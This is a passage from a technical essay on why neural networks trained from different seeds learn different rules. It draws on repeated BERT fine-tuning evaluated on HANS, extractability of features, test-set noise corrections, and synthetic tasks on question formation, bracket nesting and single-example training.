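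One experiment in *Neural Redshift* comes closer. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the correct answer. Teney and colleagues then tested the networks on images where only one of the two was informative. They varied how complex a function the networks favoured by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, networks with small constants relied on the colour, the simpler cue, while those with intermediate constants were better at using the digit.

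The data were the same throughout, so the architecture influenced which cue the networks used. It is less certain that it did so only through the prior, because the constant also multiplies the gradients passed back through each layer and may therefore change how training proceeds. The test measures how much networks rely on each cue, and a network can rely partly on both, so the scores do not directly give the share of seeds that learned each rule.

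The method from the MNIST study could measure that share, since it doesn't require the test inputs to resemble the training data. A researcher could train many networks on the coloured digits and replace the 100 ordinary test images with images whose colour and digit indicate different answers. The Gaussian process would predict how the networks split between the two rules, and the trained networks would show the actual split. If the posterior put 99% of its weight on the colour rule and the runs still divided evenly, the training process would have to be responsible. If both splits were even, the prior could explain the variation, but the result would not show whether the prior was weak or the rules were nearly tied. However, a standard Gaussian process cannot represent feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data during training, so a mismatch could come from either the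 infinite-width approximation or the path that training took.

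## Repeated fine-tuning of pretrained language models

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT in an experiment that comes closer to measuring a choice between rules. They tested the copies on kinds of sentences for which a shallow rule and a correct analysis of the grammar give different answers. The training sentences were ordinary English, with no examples removed to make the data ambiguous.

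### The inference task and the HANS test

The copies learned natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training examples came from the MNLI dataset. In one, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". In another, the premise places the speaker in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that the speaker has a house there. The hypothesis may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.

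In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the words of its premise is usually an entailment. A model can therefore score well by using shortcuts, and a separate dataset called HANS tests for three of them:

- With the lexical overlap heuristic, a model accepts any hypothesis built from words in the premise. It would wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.
- With the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
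- With the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete phrase or clause in the premise's sentence tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

For each of the three heuristics, HANS has one category of sentence pairs on which the heuristic gives the right answer and one on which it gives the wrong answer. Each of the six categories contains five grammatical constructions. HANS does not distinguish contradiction from neutral, so a model that guessed at random between entailment and non-entailment would score 50%. A model that always followed the heuristics would score 100% on the three categories where they give the right answer and 0% on the other three.

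### What varied across the 100 runs

Each run made three passes through the MNLI training data and adjusted the weights of both BERT and the new output layer. On new MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. On the remaining 28%, some were right and others wrong, so even in-distribution, copies with similar scores disagreed a fair amount.

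The HANS scores were high and steady wherever the heuristics gave the right answer, with no copy below 93% in any of the three categories. The large variation was in the lexical overlap pairs that are not entailments. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, and it depended heavily on the construction:

| Construction | Example of a non-entailment | Range over 100 runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
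| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0–66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4–76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9–67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12–72% | 45% |
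| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0–4% | 1% |

On the non-entailment examples for the other two heuristics, the copies varied less and were mostly wrong. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% for the subsequence heuristic and from 3% to 24% for the constituent heuristic. However, accuracy on one construction varied almost as much as it did on the swapped sentences. Copies scored between 14% and 70% on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". The average for that construction's category stayed low because nearly every copy failed on most of the other constructions in it.

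### Graded scores and separate rules

The scores vary too little for the copies to divide cleanly into some that learned the heuristic and others that learned English syntax. On the lexical overlap non-entailments, the mean score was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If every copy had scored either 0% or 100%, the same mean would imply a standard deviation of about 45 points. For swapped sentences alone, the standard deviation was 17 points, compared with about 39 for a clean split.

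The results on passives are further evidence that the copies did not each learn one of just two rules. A copy that had learned to work out who did what to whom would reject "The student stopped the doctor" as well as the swapped sentences. No copy scored above 4% on passives, not even those that did best on swaps. So the copies seem to have learned different mixtures of partial rules, and every mixture included the heuristic for passives.

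The wide range could also exaggerate how different the copies are. A classifier computes a continuous score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. If all the copies gave swapped sentences scores close to the boundary between entailment and non-entailment, a slight shift in those scores would change the answers to hundreds of similar sentences at once. Copies that computed almost the same function would then have very different accuracies. A general bias against "entailment" cannot be the whole explanation, because every copy correctly labeled at least 93% of the lexical overlap pairs that are entailments. But a small shift that mainly affected borderline sentences would be compatible with that result. The distribution of the underlying scores would show whether the copies learned substantially different functions or only scored these sentences on different sides of the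 boundary.

For these reasons, the formula that converts a split between two rules into a gap in bits does not apply to the BERT results.

### Equally attractive minima

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to equally attractive local minima, which are settings of the weights at which any small change increases the training loss. To reduce the variation, they propose models with stronger inductive biases and training data that covers more linguistic phenomena.

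They recorded only the copies' answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the copies ended in separate minima. Later researchers examined the loss between pairs of these copies, and their results belong with the evidence on training paths. But the HANS scores allow a partial test of the other half of the explanation, the weak bias.

A learner with a weak bias on every question should vary on every question that the training data leave open. The copies varied widely on swapped sentences but hardly at all on passives. They shared the same architecture, pretrained weights and training data, so the prior was equally steep for both constructions. If the copies were samples from a posterior, the competing rules must have been much closer in complexity for swaps than for passives. Near-tied rules therefore describe the swaps better than a uniformly weak bias does, but the steepness of the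 prior remains unknown. The agreement on passives could also come from the training data, if MNLI contains many passive paraphrases labelled as entailments.

MNLI contained some evidence against the heuristic. According to the paper that introduced HANS, about 90% of the MNLI training examples with lexical overlap were entailments. A model that always followed the heuristic would get the other 10% wrong, so a more accurate rule should gain an advantage as examples accumulate. But the copies may have handled many of these exceptions in other ways, for instance by treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. They could then fit the training data fairly well without learning to distinguish subjects from objects.

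It is also unclear whether the runs had settled. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several language models from ten seeds each and measured their accuracy repeatedly during training. Accuracy changed smoothly on MNLI but fluctuated considerably on HANS and on a test of numerical reasoning. On the numerical test, it could change dramatically between consecutive checkpoints of a single run. Part of the variation between seeds may therefore depend on when training happened to stop.

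To see how much the stopping point mattered, Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint from each BERT run and tested it on the remaining 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Accuracy does fluctuate during training, but choosing a better stopping point does not remove the differences between seeds.

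### How pretraining changes which rule is simple

The simplicity argument is about the prior of a network with random weights, but BERT's fine-tuning started from pretrained weights. Pretraining had made some features of a sentence easy to detect in BERT's internal representations and left others hard to detect. For a fine-tuned model, the simplest rule may be the one that uses the most accessible features, even if that rule is complicated to write down.

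Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this accessibility "extractability" and measure it in bits. They train a classifier to detect a feature, giving it the data in successively larger blocks. Before training on each new block, they calculate how many bits it would take to communicate the block's correct labels to someone who already had the classifier's predictions. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, the later blocks need few bits and the total is low. The total is a kind of description length, like the compressed lengths used for small networks, but it depends on what the model can already represent.

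Their experiments set a target feature, which always determines the correct label, against a spurious feature that often occurs with it. In one dataset, the model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The target feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun directly before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Replacing "wound" with "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the spurious feature.

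The training sets started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so either feature alone predicted every label. Lovering and colleagues then added different proportions of sentences that had only the spurious feature. For each of 20 pairs of features, they recorded the smallest proportion at which the model relied almost perfectly on the target feature.

Models needed fewer of these counterexamples when the target was easy to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the proportion of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned the target even from data with no counterexamples.

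In a simpler version of the experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network without pretraining on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to rely on it. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, which had a description length about 1,000 times that of the spurious feature, the network failed to rely on the target even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

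These results suggest why the BERT copies could accept swapped sentences even though BERT represents the information needed to reject them. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier recovered semantic roles, such as who performs an action, from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Word overlap is presumably even easier to extract. If so, a copy that followed the word-overlap heuristic may have learned the simplest rule available to it, and its failure on HANS would not be evidence against a simplicity prior.

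The evidence is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable, then checking whether the fine-tuned model relies on it more.

They used only three seeds for each setting, too few to estimate how often runs learn each rule. But their 20 pairs of features would work well for measuring steepness as described earlier. A researcher could fine-tune 100 copies on each fully ambiguous dataset and compare the odds of learning the target with the difference in description length. If seeds varied just as much when one feature was far easier to extract, near-ties could not explain the variation.

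### Real differences and test-set noise

A test score can vary between runs even if all the networks are equally good. Each network gets some borderline examples right by luck, and a test set of limited size does not average this out completely. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to remove this noise. If errors on different examples are independent, they account for a predictable amount of variance, and whatever remains reflects real differences in accuracy:

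real variance ≈ Var(score) − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Here n is the number of test examples, and eᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The exact estimate multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1), which makes almost no difference for a large test set.

Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 from 60,000 different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but he estimated that this would be only 0.033 without the noise from using a finite test set. Seeds that did well on one half of the test set had almost no advantage on the other half. When he fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the same correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 points to an estimated 0.21. In-distribution differences between seeds can therefore be largely an artefact of the test set.

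The variation on HANS is not an artefact of this kind. Zhou and colleagues had already split the variance of BERT's scores into the same two parts. On MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS, the total was 1.51 points, and independent errors alone would have produced only 0.10. The variance on HANS was more than 200 times what independent errors would have produced because the answers to different examples changed together from run to run.

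Zhou and colleagues trace these correlations to how HANS was built. Its sentences come from templates filled with a small set of words, and a model tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together. Learned rules should also produce such correlations, since a network that learns how to handle swapped subjects and objects should do so in every sentence of that type. The correlations therefore support the view that the copies learned different general patterns. They could equally result from a boundary shift, which would also move all the sentences from a template in the same direction.

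The composition of a test set strongly affects how much variation it reveals. The overall HANS score varied by only about four points across Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT runs, because it averages one highly variable category with five steadier ones. A test built from a few templates can instead magnify a single difference. For reasoning about quantities, the correlated part of the standard deviation was 3.45 points on artificial sentences and 0.31 on sentences from natural sources. Copies that differ on many separate patterns may still get similar totals on natural text, because their advantages and disadvantages cancel.

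Real variation between seeds also increases under distribution shift in image classification. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, it was 0.257 points, about 57 times the variance. He says the reason is unknown. This is still far below the 12 points in HANS's most variable category, so distribution shift does not by itself produce variation that large.

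A measure with a sharp cutoff can make modest differences look large. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits and checked how many of 100 test images each network could be proven to classify consistently under any disturbance up to a small fixed size. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 percentage points for ordinary accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images that passed this check. That share averaged 81.6% at a disturbance size of 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a change of only about 0.001 in the disturbance that a typical network could tolerate.

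Le and Cao also compared each network's results on two halves of the images. The correlation was at least 96.6% for the digits, so the differences between networks were lasting and not due to luck with particular images. On photographs of frost on Mars, it was as low as 31.1%. A similar comparison for HANS could use different constructions as the halves. If copies that did well on swaps also did well on relative clauses, they would probably have some broader ability to identify subjects and objects.

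### Changing the pretrained model

All 100 BERT copies started from one pretrained model, so the variation among them might be specific to that model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orderings. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised processors, which helps explain why most researchers reuse a single model. On most standard language tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new ones.

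Sellam and colleagues also provide the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for measuring how much uncertainty comes from the pretraining seeds, the fine-tuning seeds and the choice of test examples. It repeatedly samples the models and test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular seeds and examples used.

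Sellam and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues, who found substantial differences between pretrained models of the same architecture on several such tests of language understanding. This is consistent with the conjecture that repeating the pretraining would add to the variation on HANS. A researcher could test the conjecture directly by fine-tuning each of the 25 models on MNLI from many seeds. If the 25 groups of runs had very different average HANS scores, pretraining would determine much of the architecture's apparent bias. If the groups overlapped almost completely, the original 100 runs would be more representative than their shared starting point suggests.

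A larger change in pretraining does alter the results. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it on about ten times as much text and modified the training task. In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) fine-tuned 30 copies of RoBERTa on MNLI and compared them with the 100 BERT copies. RoBERTa's average MNLI score was only slightly higher (86% compared with 84%), but on swapped subjects and objects its copies scored between 67% and 99%, and even the worst did better than the best BERT copy.

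The variation also shifted to different constructions. For swapped sentences, the standard deviation fell from 17 points with BERT to 6 with RoBERTa. For passives, which BERT copies almost always got wrong, it rose from 1 point to 10, and individual RoBERTa copies scored from 1% to 41%. The BERT scores came from a separate study, so differences in the fine-tuning procedure may have contributed to these changes, but they would have to be large to explain a rise in the average score on swaps from 19% to 91%.

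This pattern fits the idea that pretraining affects how evenly matched the competing rules are. If RoBERTa's extra pretraining made grammatical roles easier to extract, the correct treatment of swaps would have become strongly favored over the heuristic, while the correct treatment of passives would have gone from strongly disfavored to competitive with it. Seeds would then vary most on the constructions where neither answer has a clear advantage. Diender's comparison does not test this directly, since it measures only the models' answers, not how easily they can extract the features.

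Higher average accuracy does not guarantee closer agreement between seeds, even on in-distribution data. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT, but its errors on MNLI overlapped less from seed to seed. Diender measured the overlap between two copies of a model by dividing the number of errors they shared by the number that either made. It was about two-thirds for BERT and one-half for RoBERTa.

### Whether the variation shrinks with scale

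Zhou and colleagues tested base and large versions of three families of pretrained models, with ten seeds each. For each model, the table gives the standard deviation on two tests relative to that on MNLI, adjusted for dataset size.

| Family | HANS, base | HANS, large | Numerical test, base | Numerical test, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.95 | 18.47 | 13.65 | 21.88 |
| RoBERTa | 15.42 | 10.27 | 25.75 | 27.38 |
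| XLNet | 6.60 | 10.67 | 13.33 | 15.93 |

The ratio rose with model size in five of the six comparisons and fell in the other. An increase does not necessarily mean more variation on HANS, because the ratio would also rise if a larger model were more stable on MNLI. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, wide enough to account for every difference in the table. The results show no consistent decrease in variation as models grow, but a moderate trend in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

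Jordan's paraphrase experiment had far more runs, 1,000 for each model, and he estimated that the real standard deviation rose from 0.21 points for BERT-base to 2.08 for BERT-large. This differs from the variation on HANS, though, because fine-tuning BERT-large is unstable. The accuracy of its runs differed by more than 15 points on data from the same source as the training set. Earlier researchers found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer with smaller steps could reduce the instability. Runs that fail in this way have not found different rules that fit the data equally well, so they are weak evidence about a simplicity prior.

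All of these models are small by current standards, and extrapolating from them to today's language models would be unreliable. A clear decrease in variation at larger sizes could mean that the prior has become steeper, or only that pretraining has made the correct rule easier to extract, because scores cannot differ much once nearly every copy answers a type of question correctly. RoBERTa's copies became more consistent on swaps as their average approached 100%, and less consistent on passives as their average rose from near zero. A comparison across sizes should therefore use questions that models of each size answer correctly only part of the time, since a fixed test that the larger models have almost mastered would make them look more consistent than they are.

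## Repeated training on data that fits two rules

The BERT copies learned mixtures of partial rules from ordinary English, so nobody could sort them by rule. Researchers can get a cleaner result by writing training examples that fit two known rules, training many networks on them, and testing each network on inputs where the rules give different answers. They can also change the examples and check whether this changes how the runs split between the rules, which is hard to do with a natural dataset.

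### Early experiments

In the question-formation experiments of 2018, the variation between seeds depended on the architecture. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and attention lets it look back at earlier words as it produces its answer. Most of the 100 LSTMs with attention fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. McCoy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the main clause's auxiliary from each network's internal summary of the sentence. The classifiers did well on both types of LSTM, so even architectures that mostly followed the linear rule kept the information that the hierarchical rule requires.

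In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained more than 3,500 networks on question formation and a second grammar task. A simple recurrent network with attention chose the correct auxiliary for 17% to 90% of the withheld questions, depending on the seed. Median accuracy also changed with details that have no obvious connection to grammar. Limiting the size of the values an LSTM can store raised its median from 5% to 43%, perhaps because unlimited values make it easier to count words and so to use their order.

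Other researchers found similar variation in tasks without any grammar. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 LSTMs to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from a matching set. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. They therefore fit a rule that treats each symbol separately, but also many rules that depend on length or on the absence of repeats. All 50 LSTMs scored between 99.7% and 99.9% on new strings of the same kind, but between 0.15% and 97.6% on strings of 11 to 15 symbols.

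Networks that did well on long strings tended to do badly on strings with repeats (correlation −0.71), and the network that scored best on long strings scored worst on repeats. So different seeds picked up different accidental patterns, rather than simply ranging from a poor rule to a good one. However, Weber and colleagues ended each run as soon as its validation accuracy stopped rising, and longer training might have changed some of these rules.

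Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, used far more runs, training 50,000 small recurrent networks on eight lookup tables, each of which turns any three-bit string into another. They also trained the networks on all 64 ways of applying two tables in succession, withholding two of the eight possible inputs for each combination. A network could fit the training data by memorising the results for each combination, but it could answer the withheld cases reliably only by applying one table and then the other. The networks averaged 19.6% on those cases, and about 2% of them scored above 80%.

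To find out why some networks succeeded, Liška and colleagues took the initial weights of one of the best networks and one of the worst, and trained 1,000 more networks from each. The two sets of scores were distributed similarly, so the order of examples and updates seems to have determined whether a run succeeded. They tested only two starting points, but the result suggests that a seed's effect can come almost entirely from what happens during training.

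### Which sentences determine the rule

Qin and colleagues returned to question formation to find out which part of the training data determines the learned rule. They trained six-layer Transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds for each dataset. The main datasets combined questions with declarations, which the network only had to copy. The questions were always ambiguous, and only the declarations differed between datasets.

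The declarations were either centre-embedded or right-branching. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end. A subject and its verb are close together in a right-branching sentence, so a network can match them using only the words just before the verb. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to connect a subject with a verb that may be several words away.

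Every network answered new questions of the training type perfectly. The networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule on the withheld questions when all the declarations were centre-embedded, but none of the 50 seeds learned it when no declarations were.

With only right-branching declarations, these networks scored about 25%, roughly what they would get by guessing among the language's four auxiliaries. The linear rule would have given them 0%. Their training data had no relative clauses attached to subjects, and they followed neither rule when tested on them. Making 1% of the declarations centre-embedded, or 500 sentences in a dataset of 100,000, was enough to lower the score to 0%, and the networks then consistently followed the linear rule.

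At the other end of the scale, replacing only 1% of the centre-embedded declarations with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in tense inflection, a task in which a network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. The hierarchical rule, which makes the verb agree with its subject, correctly turns "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would produce "smile". In training, the subject and the nearest noun were always both singular or both plural, so the two rules gave the same answer. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences, which indicates that they leaned towards the linear rule. As the share rose to 50%, most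 networks came to follow the hierarchical rule.

### How ambiguous data can change the odds

These results can be reconciled with the odds formula, according to which ambiguous examples leave the ratio between two rules unchanged. The formula applies to complete functions, and these networks had to predict every word of every sentence, including the declarations. Centre-embedded declarations rule out functions that match verbs with nouns only by distance. The remaining functions need some way of representing sentence structure, and the hierarchical question rule can use the same machinery with little added complexity. A simplicity prior could therefore favour the hierarchical rule when the data contain such declarations and the linear rule when they do not, even though no question in the data distinguishes between the two.

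The effect of small proportions is harder to explain this way. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded declarations leaves 49,500 of them in place, and those rule out almost the same functions as before. If runs sampled from the posterior over functions that fit, the split should barely change. The frequency of each kind of sentence must therefore matter in a way that this version of the posterior leaves out. For example, frequent sentences contribute more to the training steps, so they may determine which mechanisms a network develops first.

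Ahuja and colleagues argue that Transformers learn the hierarchical rule because the hierarchical grammar is simpler. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule appears later in training than the linear one, or why runs disagree. A small difference in complexity would be enough to explain the disagreement. The Bayesian account doesn't cover the delay, since a posterior describes where runs end, not the order in which they learn things.

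### Stable and oscillating runs

Some networks never settled on a rule. They continued to answer ordinary questions perfectly while their accuracy on the withheld questions rose and fell, in some cases even late in training, when the learning rate had decayed. Qin and colleagues measured this instability with total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|

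Aₜ is the accuracy on the withheld questions at checkpoint t, and T is the number of checkpoints. Training ran for 300,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 2,000, so T is about 150. A network whose accuracy switched once from 0% to 100% would have a total variation of about 0.007, while one that alternated between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint would have 0.6.

They then compared five mixtures of the two kinds of declaration. In every mixture, the stable runs ended with a score of either 0% or 100%. When one kind of declaration dominated, fewer runs oscillated, and the stable ones usually learned the same rule. When 10% of the declarations were right-branching, some stable runs learned the linear rule and others the hierarchical rule, while the remaining runs oscillated and often ended at intermediate scores.

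Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups are clearly separate only if one leaves out the unstable runs. Their measure of stability may also sharpen the contrast, because accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A network that strongly favours one auxiliary can therefore keep changing internally without any change in its score. Even so, the result is very different from that of the BERT experiment, in which the scores formed a single broad range.

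Agreement between seeds depends heavily on when the networks are tested. On the original question-formation data, every run scored 0% on the withheld questions at about the time its training loss levelled off. With further training on the same data, some runs moved towards the hierarchical rule, and the networks then disagreed widely. A researcher who had stopped when the loss levelled off would have found complete agreement between seeds and inferred a gap of several bits in favour of the linear rule.

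### Variety in the training sentences

Qin and colleagues also varied how many different sentence structures the declarations had. Two sentences have the same structure if they differ only in vocabulary, like "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". They kept the number of declarations at 50,000, made all of them centre-embedded, and counted how many of the 50 runs scored above 95% or below 5%. They took a score in either range as a sign that the network had learned a general rule.

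With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentences whose structure matched or resembled one in the training data, and guessed on the rest. Between about 5 and 20 structures, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared when 99% of the declarations were right-branching and only the remaining 1% varied in structure, except that runs in the final stage settled on the linear rule.

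A network can therefore memorise particular structures instead of learning either of the two rules that the task was meant to compare. With little variety, memorising is simple because there are only a few structures to store. Each new structure makes it more complex, while the complexity of a general rule stays the same. If networks tend to learn whatever is simpler for them, seeds should disagree most where memorising and a general rule are equally complex, and the oscillation at intermediate variety fits that prediction. Nobody has measured this complexity directly, though, so this remains only a plausible explanation.

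### Counting and nesting in bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, kept the data the same and varied the network. They trained 270 small Transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets. The networks had to accept the half that were properly nested, such as "(()())", and reject the half that had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could classify every training string correctly by comparing these two numbers or by checking the nesting.

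The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, such as "))((". A network that follows the equal-count rule accepts all of them and scores 0%, while one that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them and scores 100%. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues used five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training data.

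All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The table shows how many scored exactly 0%, how many scored at least 90%, and how many followed a third rule that the researchers had not planned for.

| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% (equal count) | At least 90% (close to nesting) | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

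Li and colleagues conclude that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. The one-layer networks support this well, since the 11 not counted in the last three columns also leaned towards the equal-count rule. The conclusion is less convincing for the deeper networks, 147 of which scored above 0% but below 90%. The clusters appear in a t-SNE plot, which places similar networks close together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The researchers again found a linear cluster and a hierarchical one in a separate set of 79 Transformers trained on question formation.

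The 18 networks in the last column accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that a network should reject. They must have used an accurate method on ordinary strings and the cruder first-symbol rule on the unfamiliar test strings. Many other one-layer networks passed through a stage with the same test score earlier in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from that stage, and that later learning suppressed it only on familiar kinds of input.

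A description of this combination must include both methods and how to switch between them, so it is presumably longer than a description of the equal-count rule alone. Yet 18 of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay learned the combination, while none of the 60 with weight decay did. A strong preference for short descriptions would predict the result with weight decay but not the result without it.

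### Depth and weight decay

Weight decay made the equal-count rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in those with two. With the strongest weight decay, all the two-layer networks learned the nesting rule, at least approximately. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

In a Bayesian reading, weight decay corresponds to a prior that favours small weights, so it should favour whichever rule a network can compute with smaller weights. Which rule that is could easily depend on depth, since one layer may be too few to check nesting at all, while two may be enough to do it with small weights. Li and colleagues did not compare the sizes of the weights that each rule needs, but their results show that no single ranking of the two rules by simplicity can hold for all these networks. Two-layer networks seldom followed the equal-count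 rule, even though it is simpler to describe, since a nested string has to meet the same condition and an additional one.

One rule may also fit the training data slightly better than the other. The correct answer is to reject every training string in which closing brackets outnumber opening ones at some point. A network that checks for this as well as counting brackets can assign higher probability to the correct answer, which lowers its training loss. Some networks might therefore learn the nesting rule because it fits slightly better, even if it is more complex.

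Results varied with the seed even when the settings were held constant. Initial weights and data order had similar effects, and in some cases changing just one of them moved the test score by more than 90 percentage points. In the lookup-table experiment, by contrast, the initial weights seemed to make no difference.

Li and colleagues also found that, on ordinary strings, only some networks had an attention head that distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. The variation is therefore unlikely to come only from small shifts in borderline scores, a possibility that the BERT results left open. Disabling the attention patterns made some of these networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so the heads are better evidence of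 which rule a network learned than of how it applies that rule.

### Learning from a single example

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, created ambiguity by reducing the training data to as little as one example. In one task, the example paired a string of *l* identical symbols with a string twice as long. A network could learn to double the length of its input, to add *l* symbols, or to give the memorised output every time. The researchers trained 100 networks of each type and counted those whose answers matched one rule on every test input. The results for LSTMs with attention depended strongly on the length of the example:

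| Length of example (*l*) | Add | Double | Memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% | 18% |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The network and its training procedure are the same in every row. Seeds agree almost completely at lengths 5 and 20 and disagree at length 10. An experiment that used only one of these lengths could have found either strong agreement or wide variation, depending on the length. Transformers memorised the example at every length, as did convolutional networks, which process a string through small sliding windows.

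Counting matches is little use when most networks follow no rule exactly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured each rule's description length for a given type of network, much as Lovering and colleagues later did for features of sentences. They added up the negative logarithms of the probabilities a network gave the rule's outputs, retraining the network after each output. The total is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

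### The odds calculation on one split

At length 10, forty networks learned to add and 28 learned to double. The odds are 1.43 to 1, so the odds formula gives an implied gap of log₂(1.43), or about 0.5 bits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2 bits, which includes zero.

The average description lengths were 13.69 nats for adding and 18.16 for doubling, a difference of 6.4 bits. If description length measured complexity and the prior halved with each bit, adding should have beaten doubling by about 87 to 1. The observed odds would instead imply a steepness of about a = 0.08. Other splits in the same study give similarly low values:

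| LSTM and length of example | Runs per 100 | Gap from runs (bits) | Gap in description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attention, 10 | Add 40, double 28 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| With attention, 10 | Add 40, memorise 18 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| With attention, 15 | Double 83, add 15 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| Without attention, 15 | Double 65, add 7 | 3.2 | 21.0 |

The description lengths are not independent of the runs, so this result may not measure steepness any better than a single split does, though it seems to indicate a weak prior. A network that has learned to double gives the outputs of the adding rule a tiny probability, and a few such networks can add many nats to the average for adding, so the average depends heavily on how confident those networks were. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm would give a gap of roughly 0.5 bits, because 40 networks followed one rule and 28 the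 other.

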